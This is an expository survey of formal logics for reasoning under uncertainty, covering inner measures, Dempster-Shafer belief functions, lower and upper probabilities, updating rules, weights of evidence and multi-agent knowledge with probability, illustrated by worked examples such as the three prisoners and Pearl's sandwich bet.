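A strict Bayesian will ask for q and, without evidence about it, will probably choose 1/2 and answer 3/4. That's a reasonable guess, but the resulting model treats the 1/2 for the coin and the 1/2 for Susan alike, though only the coin's has any evidence behind it. Fagin and Halpern's model distinguishes them, but it sometimes doesn't determine what to do. Suppose a ticket pays a dollar if Ron's suit is single-breasted. At 50 cents or less, buying it doesn't lose money on average, whatever Susan does. At 70 cents, the Bayesian buys, but the interval doesn't determine whether to buy.

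### Belief functions

Glenn Shafer had proposed a different way to avoid single probabilities in 1976, building on work by Arthur Dempster. In Dempster-Shafer theory, a reasoner's degrees of belief form a belief function Bel, which gives every set of worlds a number between 0 and 1 under three conditions:

- Bel(∅) = 0, where ∅ is the empty set.
- Bel(W) = 1, where W is the set of all worlds.
- For any number of events, the belief in their union is at least the sum of the beliefs in the single events, minus the beliefs in the intersections of two, plus those in the intersections of three, and so on with alternating signs.

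For two events, the last condition is

Bel(A ∪ B) ≥ Bel(A) + Bel(B) − Bel(A ∩ B).

Probabilities satisfy this inequality with "=" in place of "≥", which gives the inclusion-exclusion formula of elementary probability. The plausibility of A, Plaus(A) = 1 − Bel(not A), is the extent to which the reasoner doesn't believe that A is false. It is never smaller than Bel(A).

When there are finitely many worlds, a mass function makes the inequality easier to understand. *A Logic of Uncertain Interpretation* (2025) defines a mass function as a probability measure on sets of worlds that gives the empty set no mass, and Bel(A) as the total mass of the subsets of A. Mass on a set supports the claim that the actual world is in that set, but doesn't favour any part of it. In the example of Ron's coin, the set of blue suits and the set of grey suits each have mass 1/2.

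The inequality holds because a piece of mass counts exactly once on each side if its set lies inside A or inside B, and only on the left if its set lies inside A ∪ B but inside neither A nor B. Conversely, applying the inequality to the sets we get by removing a single world from A shows that the mass on A can't be negative. On finite sets, the inclusion-exclusion inequalities are therefore equivalent to requiring that no mass is negative.

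### Inner measures and belief functions agree on formulas

Every inner measure is a belief function. To prove it, let A′ be a measurable event inside A whose probability equals the inner measure of A, and choose B′ for B in the same way. A measurable event inside A can't have a part of positive probability outside A′, since adding that part to A′ would give a more probable event inside A. It follows that the inner measure of A ∩ B is the probability of A′ ∩ B′. Since A′ ∪ B′ is a measurable event inside A ∪ B,

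μ_in(A ∪ B) ≥ μ(A′ ∪ B′) = μ(A′) + μ(B′) − μ(A′ ∩ B′) = μ_in(A) + μ_in(B) − μ_in(A ∩ B).

The same argument works for more than two events.

Every inner measure is a belief function, but a belief function defined on sets need not be an inner measure. Fagin and Halpern's counterexample has two worlds, a and b, with Bel({a}) = 1/2 and Bel({b}) = 0. This is a belief function, with mass 1/2 on {a} and 1/2 on {a, b}. If it were an inner measure, some measurable event inside {a} would have probability 1/2, and that event could only be {a}. Its complement {b} would then also be measurable with probability 1/2, so Bel({b}) would be 1/2 instead of 0.

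For formulas, however, the converse is true. Suppose the proposition p holds at a and fails at b. We make a separate copy of each set that has mass, with a world a₁ for the mass on {a} and worlds a₂ and b₂ for the mass on {a, b}. The measurable events {a₁} and {a₂, b₂} get probability 1/2 each, and each copy keeps the truth values of its original. Now p is true on {a₁, a₂}, whose inner measure is 1/2, and ¬p is true on {b₂}, whose inner measure is 0. These values match Bel, and they no longer conflict, because {a₁} is measurable but no formula is true only at a₁, since the same propositions hold at a₁ and a₂.

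The construction works for any finite model. The copy of a set lies entirely inside "φ is true" exactly when the original does, so the inner measure and the belief function are sums of the same masses. In an infinite model, we can first group the worlds by the truth values of the finitely many propositions in a formula, then apply the construction to the groups.

Fagin and Halpern thus show that for every probability structure there is a belief structure (a set of worlds with a belief function and truth values) that agrees with it on the weight of every formula, and vice versa. Weight formulas therefore cannot distinguish a Dempster-Shafer reasoner from one with an ordinary probability space and some nonmeasurable events. This result covers what someone believes at one time, but not how to combine or update beliefs, where the two readings differ.

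According to *Visions of a generalized probability theory* (2018), several works of the late 1980s linked inner measures to belief functions. More recently, *A Logic of Uncertain Interpretation* obtained belief functions from a probability measure on the original worlds, without copying them. In that logic, the uncertainty is about how to interpret the formulas.

### New axioms, same complexity

To reason about such models, we read w(φ) as the inner measure of the set where φ is true, and 1 − w(¬φ) as its outer measure. The additivity axiom is no longer sound, as Ron's suits show. Fagin and colleagues replaced it with the inclusion-exclusion inequalities, one for each number of formulas. The case of two is

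w(φ ∨ ψ) ≥ w(φ) + w(ψ) − w(φ ∧ ψ).

They also had to add the axiom w(false) = 0, which used to follow from additivity. Without it, a function that gives every formula, even a contradiction, weight 1 would satisfy the other axioms.

Applying the inequality to p and ¬p gives w(p) + w(¬p) ≤ 1, and the sum can now be as low as 0, for a reasoner who has no idea about p. From w(rain) = w(wind) = 2/3 we still get w(rain ∧ wind) ≥ 1/3, because the weight of "rain or wind" is at most 1. The theorem "w(blue) ≥ w(yellow) or w(yellow) ≥ w(blue)" also still holds, but it is no longer a problem because it compares two lower bounds, which are both 0 for the marbles.

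The completeness proof follows the same plan as before, but it now has one unknown mass for each nonempty set of atoms rather than one unknown number for each atom. Two propositions therefore give 15 unknowns instead of four. We use the new axioms to prove that no mass is negative.

Satisfiability stays NP-complete even though n propositions give 2^(2^n) − 1 masses, because the shifting argument still applies. If a formula has k basic inequalities, we can move mass around until at most k + 1 sets carry any. In each of these sets, for each of the t different weights w(φ) in the formula, we keep one world where φ is false, if there is one. This preserves whether φ is true throughout the set, which is all that the inner measure depends on. A model with at most (k + 1)t worlds is therefore enough.

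In all these models, "p or not p" has weight 1, because every proposition is either true or false in each world. *Two-layered logics for probabilities and belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic* (2024) drops this assumption for reasoners who depend on sources, such as a witness who may contradict herself or a newspaper that may not mention an event. Belief in "p and not p" can then be positive, and "p or not p" need not hold in every case.

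### When the measurable events are the wrong shape

Nonmeasurable events cannot represent every kind of missing information. The measurable events of a space are closed under "and", so someone who has a probability for rain and a probability for wind must also have one for "rain and wind". But someone who reads separate forecasts of 2/3 for rain and 2/3 for wind may have no idea how the two are related. I think the main weakness of the approach is that it cannot represent this very ordinary kind of ignorance.

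We can represent her by the set of all probability measures that give rain and wind 2/3 each. The lower probability of an event is the smallest value these measures give it, and the upper probability is the largest (or the limiting value, if no measure attains it). Rain and wind each have lower probability 2/3. "Rain and wind" has lower probability 1/3, and "rain or wind" has 2/3, which is its value when the two always come together. A belief function with these values for rain, wind, and "rain and wind" would have to give "rain or wind" at least 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, so these lower probabilities don't form a belief function.

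However, Dempster proved in 1967 that every belief function is a lower probability. For any event A, Bel(A) is the lowest probability that A gets from the measures that give each event at least its degree of belief. To find a measure that gives A exactly Bel(A), we move the mass of each set to a single world in it, choosing a world outside A whenever there is one, so only the mass of sets that lie inside A ends up in A.

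A second example, from Halpern and Pucella, fails in a less obvious way. We can picture it as three spinners, each of which lands on 1, 2 or 3. The reasoner knows each spinner's chances but not which spinner is in use.

| Spinner | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | 0 | 3/8 | 5/8 |
| second | 5/8 | 0 | 3/8 |
| third | 3/8 | 5/8 | 0 |

Each single number has lower probability 0, and each pair of numbers has lower probability 3/8. These values always satisfy the inequality for two events, but not the one for three. A belief function would need mass 3/8 on each of the three pairs, which adds up to 9/8, but the total mass is only 1. *Upper Entropy for 2-Monotone Lower Probabilities* (2026) studies the lower probabilities that satisfy the two-event inequality, which include this example and all belief functions.

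We may be unable to distinguish belief functions from lower probabilities if we know the reasoner's numbers for only some events. *When Belief Functions and Lower Probabilities are Indistinguishable* (2021) compared the betting criteria for whether a partial list of numbers is coherent as beliefs or as lower probabilities, and found rich collections of events on which the two criteria coincide.

### The logic of upper probabilities

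Halpern and Pucella's logic, published in 2002, interprets the same formulas by sets of measures. Let u(φ) be the upper probability of φ. The lower probability is then 1 − u(¬φ), so the logic needs only one of the two. Its central axiom concerns a list of formulas φ₁, …, φₘ, possibly with repetitions. If at least k of them are true at every world, and at least k + n are true at every world where φ is, then

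u(φ₁) + … + u(φₘ) ≥ k + n·u(φ).

This is sound because, under any measure in the set, the probabilities of φ₁, …, φₘ add up to the average number of them that are true, which is at least k plus n times the probability of φ. Upper probabilities are at least as large as probabilities, so the left side is at least this large for every measure in the set, including those that make φ as probable as possible.

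Halpern and Pucella show that simpler rules won't do, using four measures on four worlds:

| Measure | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| second | 0 | 1/8 | 3/8 | 1/2 |
| third | 1/8 | 3/8 | 0 | 1/2 |
| fourth | 3/8 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/2 |

The upper probability of {a, b, c} is 3/4, from the first measure. Suppose we raise it to 0.8 and leave the other values alone. The altered function still satisfies the natural rules for two disjoint events. For example, the upper probability of their union must be at most the sum of their upper probabilities, which only limits the upper probability of {a, b, c} to 1/2 + 3/8 = 7/8. But no set of measures produces the altered function, because it violates the axiom. The sets {a, b}, {a, c} and {b, c} each have upper probability 1/2, and together they contain each of a, b and c twice. The axiom therefore requires twice the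 upper probability of {a, b, c} to be at most 3/2, so the upper probability can be at most 3/4.

Anger and Lembcke showed in 1985 that conditions of this kind characterize upper probabilities exactly. Turning their result into a completeness proof took more work, because the axiom's list of formulas can be arbitrarily long even when there are only a few worlds. Halpern and Pucella proved that for each finite number of worlds some limit on the length is enough, but their argument doesn't give the limit, so it sets no bound on how long a proof might have to be. Satisfiability is easier to bound, because a satisfiable formula of length |f| has a model with at most |f|² worlds and |f| measures. Since the satisfiability problems for probabilities, inner measures, belief functions and upper probabilities are all NP-complete, Halpern and Pucella conjectured that a single underlying result explains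 all four.

In some recent logics, each world an agent can't rule out may have its own probabilities, and together these worlds give a set of measures. In *Reasoning About Probabilities, Actions, and Knowledge in Fuzzy Modal Logic* (2026), a statement about an event's probability has a degree of truth equal to that probability, and a formula can express the lowest such degree over all accessible states. *Complexity of Łukasiewicz Modal Probabilistic Logics* (2025) covers a related family of logics, which can also express how much two probabilities differ.

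Lower and upper probabilities don't capture everything about a set of measures. If we add a fourth spinner to the three above, with chances 5/8, 3/8 and 0, no event's lower probability changes. But suppose a gamble pays, in dollars, the number the spinner lands on. Its lowest expected payoff is 13/8 dollars with three spinners and 11/8 with four, so a cautious buyer should offer 25 cents less. No weight formula can distinguish the two situations, but a language with terms for expected payoffs can. For belief functions, the degrees of belief in events do determine the lowest expected payoff of every gamble.

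## Belief as a bound or as a measure of evidence

Fagin and Halpern's equivalence theorem lets us read a degree of belief of 0.9 as a lower bound on an unknown probability. Glenn Shafer instead intended degrees of belief to measure how strongly the evidence supports a claim. In *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions* (1992), he recalled choosing the name "belief function" to distinguish these numbers from probability bounds.

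In Shafer's standard example, a witness named Betty tells him that a tree has fallen on his car. In his experience 90 per cent of witnesses like her are reliable, and what a reliable witness says is true. If Betty is unreliable, her statement is no evidence about the tree. So he puts mass 0.9 on "a tree fell" and mass 0.1 on the set of both possibilities, which gives Bel(fell) = 0.9 and Bel(didn't fall) = 0.

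The 0.9 is the frequency of reliable witnesses. None of the earlier witnesses said anything about trees and cars, so Shafer has no record of how often such reports turn out true, and he sees no unknown probability for 0.9 to bound. "There is no P(A)," he wrote. We can still define the set of all probability measures that give "fell" at least 0.9, but he regards this set as a mathematical construct with no meaning.

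Shafer modeled more complicated evidence as a randomly coded message. Someone who knows the truth picks a true statement, and a colleague encodes it with a code drawn at random from a list with known probabilities. We receive the text without knowing which code was used, so we decode it with every code on the list. Our belief in A is the total probability of the codes under which the decoded message implies A.

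Now suppose that Sally, who is independent of Betty and just as reliable, also reports a fallen tree. Dempster's rule of combination multiplies the masses of two belief functions pair by pair and gives each product to the intersection of the corresponding sets. The claim is unsupported only if both witnesses are unreliable, which has mass 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the combined belief is 0.99. If Sally says instead that no tree fell, the two can't both be reliable. The rule then discards the 0.81 that lands on the empty set and rescales the remaining 0.19 to 1, so each report gets belief 0.09/0.19, or about 0.47.

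If two forecasters each establish that rain has probability at least 0.9, we still know only that its probability is at least 0.9, so the 0.99 given by Dempster's rule makes no sense for bounds. In *Two Views of Belief*, Halpern and Fagin (1990) concluded that it makes sense to update belief functions when they generalize probabilities, and to combine them when they represent evidence. They traced the well-known problems of Dempster-Shafer theory to people who interpret belief functions in one of these ways but calculate with the rules for the other.

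### Two ways to learn a fact

The new evidence may simply be that an event B is true. Dempster's rule of combination then becomes his rule of conditioning. The mass of each set X moves to X ∩ B, the mass of sets that don't meet B disappears, and we rescale the rest. With a double bar for this rule,

Bel(A ‖ B) = (Bel(A ∪ not B) − Bel(not B)) / (1 − Bel(not B)).

Fagin and Halpern (1990), in *A New Approach to Updating Beliefs*, started from bounds instead. They took every probability measure that gives each event at least its degree of belief, conditioned each measure on B in the ordinary way, and defined Bel(A | B) as the lowest result. If Bel(B) > 0, this comes to

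Bel(A | B) = Bel(A ∩ B) / (Bel(A ∩ B) + Plaus(B∖A)),

where B∖A is the part of B outside A.

This is because an ordinary conditional probability has the form x/(x + y), where x is the probability of A ∩ B and y is that of B∖A. It is lowest when x is as small as possible and y is as large as possible, and a single measure achieves both. To construct it, we move the mass of each set to a world in B∖A if the set contains one, and otherwise to a world outside B if it contains one of those. Only sets that lie entirely inside A ∩ B then leave any mass there. We get the upper bound, Plaus(A | B), by exchanging the roles of A ∩ B and B∖A.

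Dempster's 1967 paper already contained this formula, though Fagin and Halpern described it as "lost in a welter of notation". Their main new theorem was that Bel(· | B) is also a belief function, which is hard to prove because the lowest values over a set of measures often don't form a belief function. Later papers, including *A geometric approach to conditioning belief functions* (2021), call the rule credal conditioning. Its interval always contains the one from Dempster's rule, and the two can differ a lot.

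### Three prisoners and a guard of unknown habits

The authorities will free one of three prisoners, a, b and c, chosen at random, and execute the other two. Prisoner a asks the guard to name one of the others who will die. The guard never lies, and he won't tell a whether a will die. He answers "b". Only a and c can still go free, so a concludes that his chance has risen from 1/3 to 1/2.

The guard has a choice only if a is the one who goes free. Let α be the probability that he then names b.

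| Goes free | Guard names | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| a | b | α/3 |
| a | c | (1 − α)/3 |
| b | c | 1/3 |
| c | b | 1/3 |

Given that the guard answers "b", the probability that a goes free is (α/3)/(α/3 + 1/3) = α/(1 + α). If the guard picks fairly, α = 1/2 and the probability is 1/3, so a has learned nothing about his own chances. The probability is 0 if the guard avoids naming b whenever he can, and 1/2 if he names b whenever he can.

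The story doesn't specify α. We represent this with a belief function that puts mass 1/3 on the pair of worlds where a goes free and 1/3 on each of the other two worlds. The event "a goes free and the guard says b" then has belief 0 and plausibility 1/3, while "c goes free and the guard says b" has belief and plausibility 1/3. Given that the guard says b, Fagin and Halpern's rule gives a lower bound of 0/(0 + 1/3) = 0 and an upper bound of (1/3)/(1/3 + 1/3) = 1/2 for a going free. This is exactly the range of α/(1 + α), and we assume only that the guard has some fixed α.

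Dempster's rule gives the single value 1/2. It moves the whole 1/3 from the pair of worlds to the one where the guard says b, drops the world where b goes free, and rescales. Fagin and Halpern showed that this amounts to assuming a process that produces an outcome in B whenever it can, which here means a guard with α = 1. If he had answered "c", the rule would again have given 1/2, but that requires α = 0, so no single guard fits both results.

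Shafer doesn't defend the 1/2 either. Dempster's rule doesn't apply when someone chooses the new information in a way that is biased relative to the old, as the guard did because he had to avoid naming a. Shafer adds that without evidence about the guard's habits, one can't make a good Bayesian argument, which also counts against the answer of 1/3.

The interval from 0 to 1/2 is correct as a bound, but it is uncomfortable because prisoner a began with exactly 1/3 and ends with this interval whichever name he hears. He therefore knows before asking that the answer will make his opinion vaguer.

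### Smets's belief without probability

Philippe Smets, in *The Transferable Belief Model and Other Interpretations of Dempster-Shafer's Model* (1990), went further than Shafer and removed probability from the foundations altogether. In his model, evidence leads a person to divide a fixed amount of belief among sets of possibilities. When she learns that part of a set is impossible, the belief assigned to that set transfers to the rest of it. This transfer is Dempster's conditioning, the basic operation of the model. A degree of belief is a single number, not a bound on a probability.

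In his example, an officer picks one of three soldiers at random to guard a camp with three posts. Soldier 1 always goes to post 1 or 2, soldier 2 may go to any post, and soldier 3 always goes to post 1. An attacker who knows all this has belief 1/3 that post 1 is occupied, because only soldier 3, if chosen, is certain to be there. The attacker then sees that post 2 is empty. Soldier 1, if chosen, must now be at post 1 too, so the attacker's belief rises to 2/3.

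Fagin and Halpern's formula gives a lower bound of only 1/2. In the worst case, soldier 1 always chooses post 2 and soldier 2 always chooses post 3, so finding post 2 empty rules out soldier 1 and leaves soldiers 2 and 3 equally likely. The philosopher Isaac Levi had made the underlying complaint in 1983. Dempster's rule keeps the probabilities of the officer's draw at 1/3 each, although an empty post 2 may well be evidence about whom he drew.

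Smets replied that this complaint assumes a probability for where each soldier goes. Nobody has given the attacker one, and claiming that one exists means claiming some information. In his view, anyone who accepts that one exists should use upper and lower probabilities and give up Dempster's rule. He agrees with Halpern and Fagin on this, and he says that too many authors mix the two theories.

The reply is consistent, but it leaves open what the attacker should do with his 2/3. If the soldiers have the worst-case habits, then on nights when post 2 is empty he will find post 1 occupied only half the time. Shafer had a related worry that without standard cases where the frequencies are known, such as Betty's 90 per cent, we have nothing to compare a degree of belief with.

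The evidence reading has the clear advantage that Dempster's conditioning gives the same result in whatever order the facts arrive. *The Dynamic of Belief in the Transferable Belief Model and Specialization-Generalization Matrices* (1992) derives his rule of combination as the only one that meets certain requirements of this kind. With Fagin and Halpern's rule, the order can change the result. Suppose the officer draws one of three soldiers, of whom one always guards the north gate, one always guards the south gate, and the third either guards the east gate or stays in bed. If we learn in one step that the soldier is at the north or south gate, each gate has probability exactly 1/2. If we first learn only that he isn't in bed, the rule gives each of these two gates an interval from 1/3 to 1/2. When we then learn that he isn't at the east gate, the interval becomes 2/5 to 3/5.

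The intervals don't record that north and south are equally likely under every measure we started with. Fagin and Halpern acknowledged the problem and noted that keeping the whole set of measures avoids it but takes more computation. Shafer doubted that order should be irrelevant, since in a real inquiry we can't learn the facts in reverse. His objection doesn't help here, because the two facts arrive in a possible order and the answer still differs from the one-step answer.

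### Pearl's objections

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed Bayesian networks, proposed a third description of the numbers. In *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, Pearl (1990) called Bel(A) the probability that the evidence proves A. Betty's report proves that a tree fell if she is reliable, and the probability that she is reliable is 0.9. His main objection to belief functions is that we seldom want this quantity. An engineer with a broken circuit wants to know the probability that a component is faulty, and she gains little from the probability that she could prove it faulty. Pearl did find a use in planning, where a builder may ask how likely it is that shortages will leave no alternative to a design change.

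If-then rules cause a more practical problem. Suppose hepatitis leads to some complication with strength 0.9, cirrhosis leads to it with strength 0.7, and a patient certainly has one or the other. Our degree of belief in the complication should be at least 0.7. Most expert systems built on belief functions encoded such a rule as mass on "not hepatitis, or complication". Combining the two rules then gives only 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, because the complication follows for certain only if both rules hold. Splitting a disease into subtypes, each with its own rule, can lower the figure further.

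Pearl's best-known example concerns a sandwich. Mary has made either ham or turkey. Peter will toss a fair coin and guess ham on heads and turkey on tails, and Paul wins $1,000 if the guess is right. Paul puts his chance of winning at 1/2. But his degree of belief that he will win is 0, because neither heads nor tails would prove it while he doesn't know the filling. If he learns that the filling is ham, his belief rises to 1/2, because heads would then prove that he wins. Learning that it is turkey has the same effect. Someone who acts on such beliefs will pay for information that he already knows can't change his chance of winning.

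Shafer answered that comparing our belief now with our belief given B, and given not B, means little unless we know that we are about to learn one or the other. But Paul can look, and he knows that he will find ham or turkey. Shafer concedes that in such a case it seems odd for the belief not to have risen already. His stronger point is that sets of probability measures break the same principle, as Nic Wilson had noted. For example, prisoner a starts at 1/3 but gets a lower bound of 0 from either answer. Fagin and Halpern's rule does prevent Pearl's case, in which the lower bound rises whatever we learn. They proved that if p has lower bound at least α given q, and also given not q, then it had lower bound at least α to begin with.

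The exchange ended with some agreement. Pearl's *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"* quotes Smets as saying that blind use of Dempster's rule can be very dangerous.

### Evidence as a function from priors to posteriors

Suppose Shafer had a record of how often trees fall on cars like his, and that on a given day the probability is 1/1000. Combining it with Betty's report by Dempster's rule gives 0.001/(0.001 + 0.999 × 0.1), or about 1 per cent. Her report multiplies the odds that a tree fell by ten, so the 0.9 is neither the probability that a tree fell nor a lower bound on it. Pearl pointed out that any belief function acts on an ordinary prior in this way, through one number for each world, and asked why we shouldn't just use those numbers.

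In *A Logic for Reasoning about Evidence*, first published in 2003, Halpern and Pucella built a logic from measures of evidence. In their example, Alice has picked either a fair coin or a double-headed one, and nobody has a probability for her choice. Bob watches her toss it. If the logic includes only the two coins' probabilities, he can conclude only that the next toss lands heads with probability 1/2 or with probability 1, even after a hundred heads in a row.

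Each hypothesis h gives every observation ob a probability, called its likelihood. The weight of evidence e(ob, h) is the likelihood of ob under h, divided by the sum of its likelihoods under all the hypotheses. If a coin is either fair or double-headed, one head gives the double-headed hypothesis weight 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3. For independent observations, we multiply each hypothesis's weights and rescale the products to sum to 1, so two heads give 4/5 and three give 8/9.

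These weights add up to 1 over the hypotheses, but they aren't the hypotheses' probabilities. To get the posterior probabilities, we multiply each prior probability by its weight and rescale. This is a special case of Dempster's rule, and it gives the same result as Bayes' rule. If Alice drew her coin from a barrel with a billion fair coins and one double-headed one, then after 20 heads the weight for "double-headed" is over 0.999999, while its posterior probability is about 0.001. Following Halpern and Fagin, the logic therefore treats evidence as a function from priors to posteriors.

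Its formulas can mention both. Let w⁰(h) be the weight of h before the observation and w(h) its weight afterwards. With two hypotheses, the following is valid:

(w⁰(h) = 2/3 and ob and e(ob, h) = 3/4) implies w(h) = 6/7.

A world in this logic consists of the true hypothesis, the actual observation, a prior and the likelihoods. The axioms include first-order logic, the arithmetic of the real numbers, the usual laws of probability for both w⁰ and w, and the statement that exactly one hypothesis and one observation are true. The weights of evidence for each observation must be nonnegative and add up to 1. Another axiom states the updating rule, multiplied out to avoid division:

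if ob, then w(h) · (w⁰(h₁)e(ob, h₁) + … + w⁰(hₙ)e(ob, hₙ)) = w⁰(h)e(ob, h).

These axioms are still too weak. They allow the following weights, which no likelihoods can produce:

| | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ob₁ | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| ob₂ | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

To recover the likelihoods, we multiply each row by the sum we divided it by, say x₁ and x₂. Each column must then add up to 1, because one of the observations occurs under any hypothesis. The columns for h₁ and h₂ add up to 1 only if x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 0, but then the column for h₃ adds up to 2. The last axiom therefore requires positive numbers x₁, x₂, … that make every column add up to 1. With this axiom, the system is complete.

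"There exist numbers" is a quantifier, and quantifiers make reasoning in the logic harder. Testing satisfiability in the full language takes exponential space. Without quantifiers and products, the problem is NP-complete, as it is for the logic of weight formulas, but Halpern and Pucella left open whether that smaller language has a complete set of axioms.

Bounds are useful again when the prior is uncertain. Halpern and Pucella suggest adding a knowledge operator and using a set of worlds with different priors but the same likelihoods. If Bob knows that the prior probability of the coin being double-headed is between 1/10 and 1/2, then after three heads he knows that the posterior probability is between 8/17 and 8/9. This works because the evidence is the same in all of his worlds. If he were also unsure how often each coin lands heads, the weights of evidence would differ from world to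 world, and it would not be obvious how to define the evidence.

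## Knowledge and probability for several agents

Bob's bounds on the double-headed coin came from a knowledge operator. Fagin and Halpern had combined knowledge with probability fifteen years earlier, for any number of agents, in *Reasoning about knowledge and probability*. Their language contains K_i φ and linear inequalities between weights w_i, and either kind of formula can go inside the other to any depth. For example, K_1(w_2(rain) ≥ 1/2) means that agent 1 knows that agent 2 thinks rain at least as likely as not, and w_2(K_1 rain) ≤ 1/3 means that agent 2 gives probability at most 1/3 to agent 1's knowing that it will rain.

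In Fagin and Halpern's logic, all the weights in an inequality must belong to the same agent. Van der Meyden drops this restriction, which allows formulas such as w_1(rain) > w_2(rain), meaning that agent 1 thinks rain is more likely than agent 2 does.

### A probability space for each agent at each world

A model has a set of worlds with truth values, and an equivalence relation for each agent that links the worlds she can't tell apart. It also has a probability assignment, which gives each agent a probability space at each world. The space consists of a sample space of worlds, its measurable events, and a measure on those events.

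To evaluate w_i(φ) ≥ 1/2 at a world s, we take agent i's sample space at s, find the worlds in it where φ is true, and check whether that set has probability at least 1/2. If φ contains weights or knowledge operators, we evaluate the innermost ones first. If the set isn't measurable, we use its inner measure.

In the earlier logic, a weight formula had the same truth value at every world of a model. Here it can be true at some worlds and false at others, so one agent can be unsure about another's degree of belief. *The Relationship Between Knowledge, Belief, and Certainty* (Halpern 2013, first presented in 1989) gives the example of a weather forecaster who says that rain is likely but is usually wrong. If w_A stands for Ann's weights and w_F for the forecaster's, Ann's distrust might be written w_A(w_F(rain) ≥ 1/2) < 1/3. Halpern writes the formula with a single unsubscripted w, which works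 only if the measure can vary between worlds. With one fixed measure, the inner inequality is true everywhere or nowhere, so its weight is 1 or 0 and the whole formula is equivalent to w(rain) < 1/2.

### Two coins

Two agents each toss a fair coin and see only their own result. Let p mean that agent 1's coin shows heads. The four worlds are HH, HT, TH and TT, with agent 1's coin written first.

| World | Agent 1's sample space | Agent 2's sample space |
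|---|---|---|
| HH | HH, HT | HH, TH |
| HT | HH, HT | HT, TT |
| TH | TH, TT | HH, TH |
| TT | TH, TT | HT, TT |

Each sample space consists of the two worlds that the agent can't rule out, and each world has probability 1/2. Suppose both coins landed heads, so the actual world is HH.

- w_2(p) = 1/2 is true. Agent 2's sample space is {HH, TH}, and p is true only at HH.
- w_1(w_2(p) = 1/2) = 1 is true. Agent 1's sample space is {HH, HT}. We have just checked w_2(p) = 1/2 at HH. At HT, agent 2's space is {HT, TT}, and p is true only at HT, so w_2(p) = 1/2 there too. The inner formula is true at both worlds, so its weight is 1.
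- K_1(w_2(p) = 1/2) is true, because HH and HT are also the worlds that agent 1 can't rule out.

Agent 2 is less well informed about agent 1. The weight w_1(p) is 1 at HH and 0 at TH, and agent 2 can't tell these worlds apart. He therefore knows that w_1(p) is either 0 or 1 but not which, and w_2(w_1(p) = 1) = 1/2.

### Five optional conditions

In the coin example the sample spaces fit the agents' knowledge exactly, but the general definition doesn't require this. An agent's sample space could consist entirely of worlds she has ruled out. Fagin and Halpern therefore listed conditions that a modeller may impose, and matched each with an axiom. In the table, f stands for any linear inequality between agent i's weights, or the negation of one.

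| Condition | What it requires of the model | Matching axiom |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | an agent's sample space contains only worlds she can't rule out | K_i φ implies w_i(φ) = 1 |
| Objectivity | at each world, all agents have the same probability space | an inequality true of w_i is true of w_j |
| Uniformity | an agent has the same space at every world of her sample space | f implies w_i(f) = 1 |
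| State-determined probability | an agent has the same space at every world she can't rule out | f implies K_i f |
| Measurability | every formula picks out a measurable event in every sample space | w_i(φ ∧ ψ) + w_i(φ ∧ ¬ψ) = w_i(φ) |

Consistency fails if agent 1 looks at her coin but w_1 still represents the coin's chances before the toss. At HH, K_1 p then holds while w_1(p) = 1/2. This is a sensible model of chance but a bad model of belief. The general logic allows it. *A First-Order Logic for Reasoning about Knowledge and Probability* (Tomović, Ognjanović and Doder, 2019) notes this for its extension of the system to formulas with quantifiers. In that extension, "agent i knows φ, and her probability for φ is below 1" is consistent until the consistency axiom is added.

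Objectivity is a reasonable assumption when all the agents are watching a coin that someone is about to toss. It fails in the two-coin example, because at HH agent 1 assigns p probability 1 and agent 2 assigns it 1/2. It also fails whenever private information affects an agent's probabilities.

State-determined probability fails when an agent tosses a coin that she knows is either fair or has a 1/3 chance of heads, and she has no probabilities for the two cases. Halpern models this with a different probability function for each coin. If the coin is fair, w(heads) = 1/2 is true, but the agent doesn't know it, because she can't rule out a world where w(heads) = 1/3. She does know that w(heads) is at least 1/3 and at most 1/2. The model therefore yields a set of probability measures, with lower and upper probabilities, even though every event has an exact probability at every world.

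Uniformity holds for this coin, since each sample space contains only worlds with one kind of coin, and the measure is the same at all of them. It fails for someone who is unsure of her own degree of belief. Suppose Ann's confidence in rain depends on the air pressure without her noticing. There are two worlds, both in her sample space. She gives rain probability 1/2 at the rainy one and 1/3 at the dry one. At the rainy world, w(rain) = 1/2 is true, but Ann gives that statement only probability 1/2.

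Ann's beliefs also violate Miller's principle, named after the philosopher David Miller. The one-person version requires that if you condition on your own probability for φ being a, your probability for φ becomes a. Conditioning on "my probability for rain is 1/2" leaves Ann with only the rainy world, so her probability for rain becomes 1. Halpern proved that a set of worlds with its measures satisfies the principle (stated for intervals), whatever the truth values of the basic propositions, exactly when it is uniform. Yet adding Miller's principle to the usual axioms of probability doesn't give a complete system for uniform models, because the result doesn't prove that w(p) > a implies w(w(p) > a) = 1, which follows immediately from the uniformity axiom.

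Van der Meyden observes that a model that satisfies both consistency and state-determined probability is also uniform. Consistency means that the agent's sample space contains only worlds she can't rule out, and state-determined probability means that her probability space is the same at all of those worlds.

*Probability in Epistemic Knowledge*, Perry's summary of the 1994 paper, recounts an example about measurability with a fair coin and an input bit. The bit is 0 or 1, and nobody has a probability for it. A machine acts if the coin lands heads and the bit is 1, or if it lands tails and the bit is 0. Of the four possible worlds, the two with heads together have probability 1/2, as do the two with tails, but no single world has a probability. The event that the machine acts and the event that it doesn't each contain one world from each pair, so both have inner measure 0. If inner measure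 were additive, the two values would add up to 1.

We can restore additivity by splitting the four worlds into two sample spaces, one for each value of the bit. The machine acts with probability 1/2 in both spaces, so an observer who sees neither the coin nor the bit knows that w(acts) = 1/2. But "the bit is 1" has weight 1 in one space and 0 in the other, so state-determined probability fails instead. This is why the definition allows an agent's sample space to be smaller than the set of worlds she can't rule out. Which of the two models to use depends on which probability the agent should act on.

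### Axioms, small models and complexity

The axiom system combines the S5 principles for each K_i with the axioms for weights and linear inequalities, now with agents' names attached. The old axiom that gave equal weights to propositionally equivalent formulas was enough when only propositional formulas could appear inside w, but now it needs strengthening. For example, K_2 p and K_2 K_2 p are equivalent by the S5 principles but not by propositional logic alone. Van der Meyden's version instead has a rule for inferring w_i(φ) = w_i(ψ) from a proof that φ and ψ are equivalent.

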